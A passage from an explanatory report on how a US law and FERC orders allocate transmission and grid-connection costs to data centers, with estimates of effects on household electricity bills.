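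In *Grid Funding from Data Centers in BAAJA* (2026), Goggin, Zimmerman and colleagues at the consulting firm Grid Strategies estimate that data centers would pay $55 billion toward transmission under the new policy, $35 billion more than under the current one. Edwards (2026), in *What BAAJA bill means for data centers*, reports that Heinrich's office says this is the total over ten years. If the extra $3.5 billion a year lowered everyone's rates equally, a household that uses 900 kilowatt-hours a month would save about 80 cents a month. The saving would be larger near clusters of data centers and smaller elsewhere. Customers on the main Texas grid would probably save little, because FERC generally doesn't regulate transmission rates there.

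The new policy might also help states like Maryland. If data centers in Virginia paid part of a regional line's annual cost, and PJM subtracted that payment before dividing the rest among its zones, Maryland's charge would fall too. No state tariff can do this. The effect on Maryland depends on whether FERC counts regional lines among the extra costs of serving a data center, and on how it decides which data centers caused those costs.

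FERC must also propose a detailed rule within the 90 days and finish it within a year of publishing the proposal. It has to decide which customers qualify and may treat them as a single class instead of calculating each one's costs separately. Customers that accept interruptions must get a lower transmission rate, but the law doesn't specify the discount.

The law also covers retail rates, but its effect on them is less certain. Coin Insider reports that utilities cannot charge unrelated customers for the extra retail costs of data centers, and that a data center that ends its contract is still responsible for unrecovered costs. But a month before the bill passed, Goggin and colleagues described its "Ratepayer Protection Floor" as policies that states could adopt. According to Legal 500's *BAAJA Blast Part 3* (2026), the September draft applied these retail protections to data centers of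 20 megawatts or more, a much lower threshold than in the House bill.

The transmission policy does not change PJM's capacity auction. A higher auction price might count as an extra retail cost of data centers, but a regulator would first have to estimate how much of the increase data centers caused. Anthropic's promise raises the same problem.

The Nation article *Voters Just Rejected Data Centers and Big Tech* objects that charging more for grid service encourages data centers to build their own gas plants off the grid. This could raise or lower household bills. A data center off the grid needs no new public lines and doesn't raise the capacity price, but it doesn't help pay for existing lines and still adds to demand for natural gas.

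### FERC's orders on connecting large loads

FERC has not issued a final national rule on how data centers connect to the grid. Energy Secretary Chris Wright asked for one in October 2025. On June 18, 2026, FERC instead ordered each of the six regional grid operators it regulates to defend its existing rules or propose new ones. Willkie's *FERC Directs Grid Operators to Reform Procedures for Large Loads* (2026), a law firm's analysis, says this approach can produce workable terms with less risk of lawsuits than a national rule.

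All six grid operators have now filed proposals, according to Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026). The proposals use similar tools, including deposits, contracts to recover the cost of upgrades, and service that the operator can interrupt, but they differ on how much of the cost a data center must pay and whether it has to bring its own power supply. FERC has left retail rates to the states, so even a strict connection rule wouldn't settle how a utility divides its costs between data centers and households.

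In October FERC rejected most of a PJM plan that would have let PJM cut power to large loads without matching new generation, Howland (2026) reports in *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*. FERC said the plan intruded on state authority and appeared discriminatory. Bowring's proposal also relies on cutting power to data centers that haven't arranged new supply, so it could run into the same objections.
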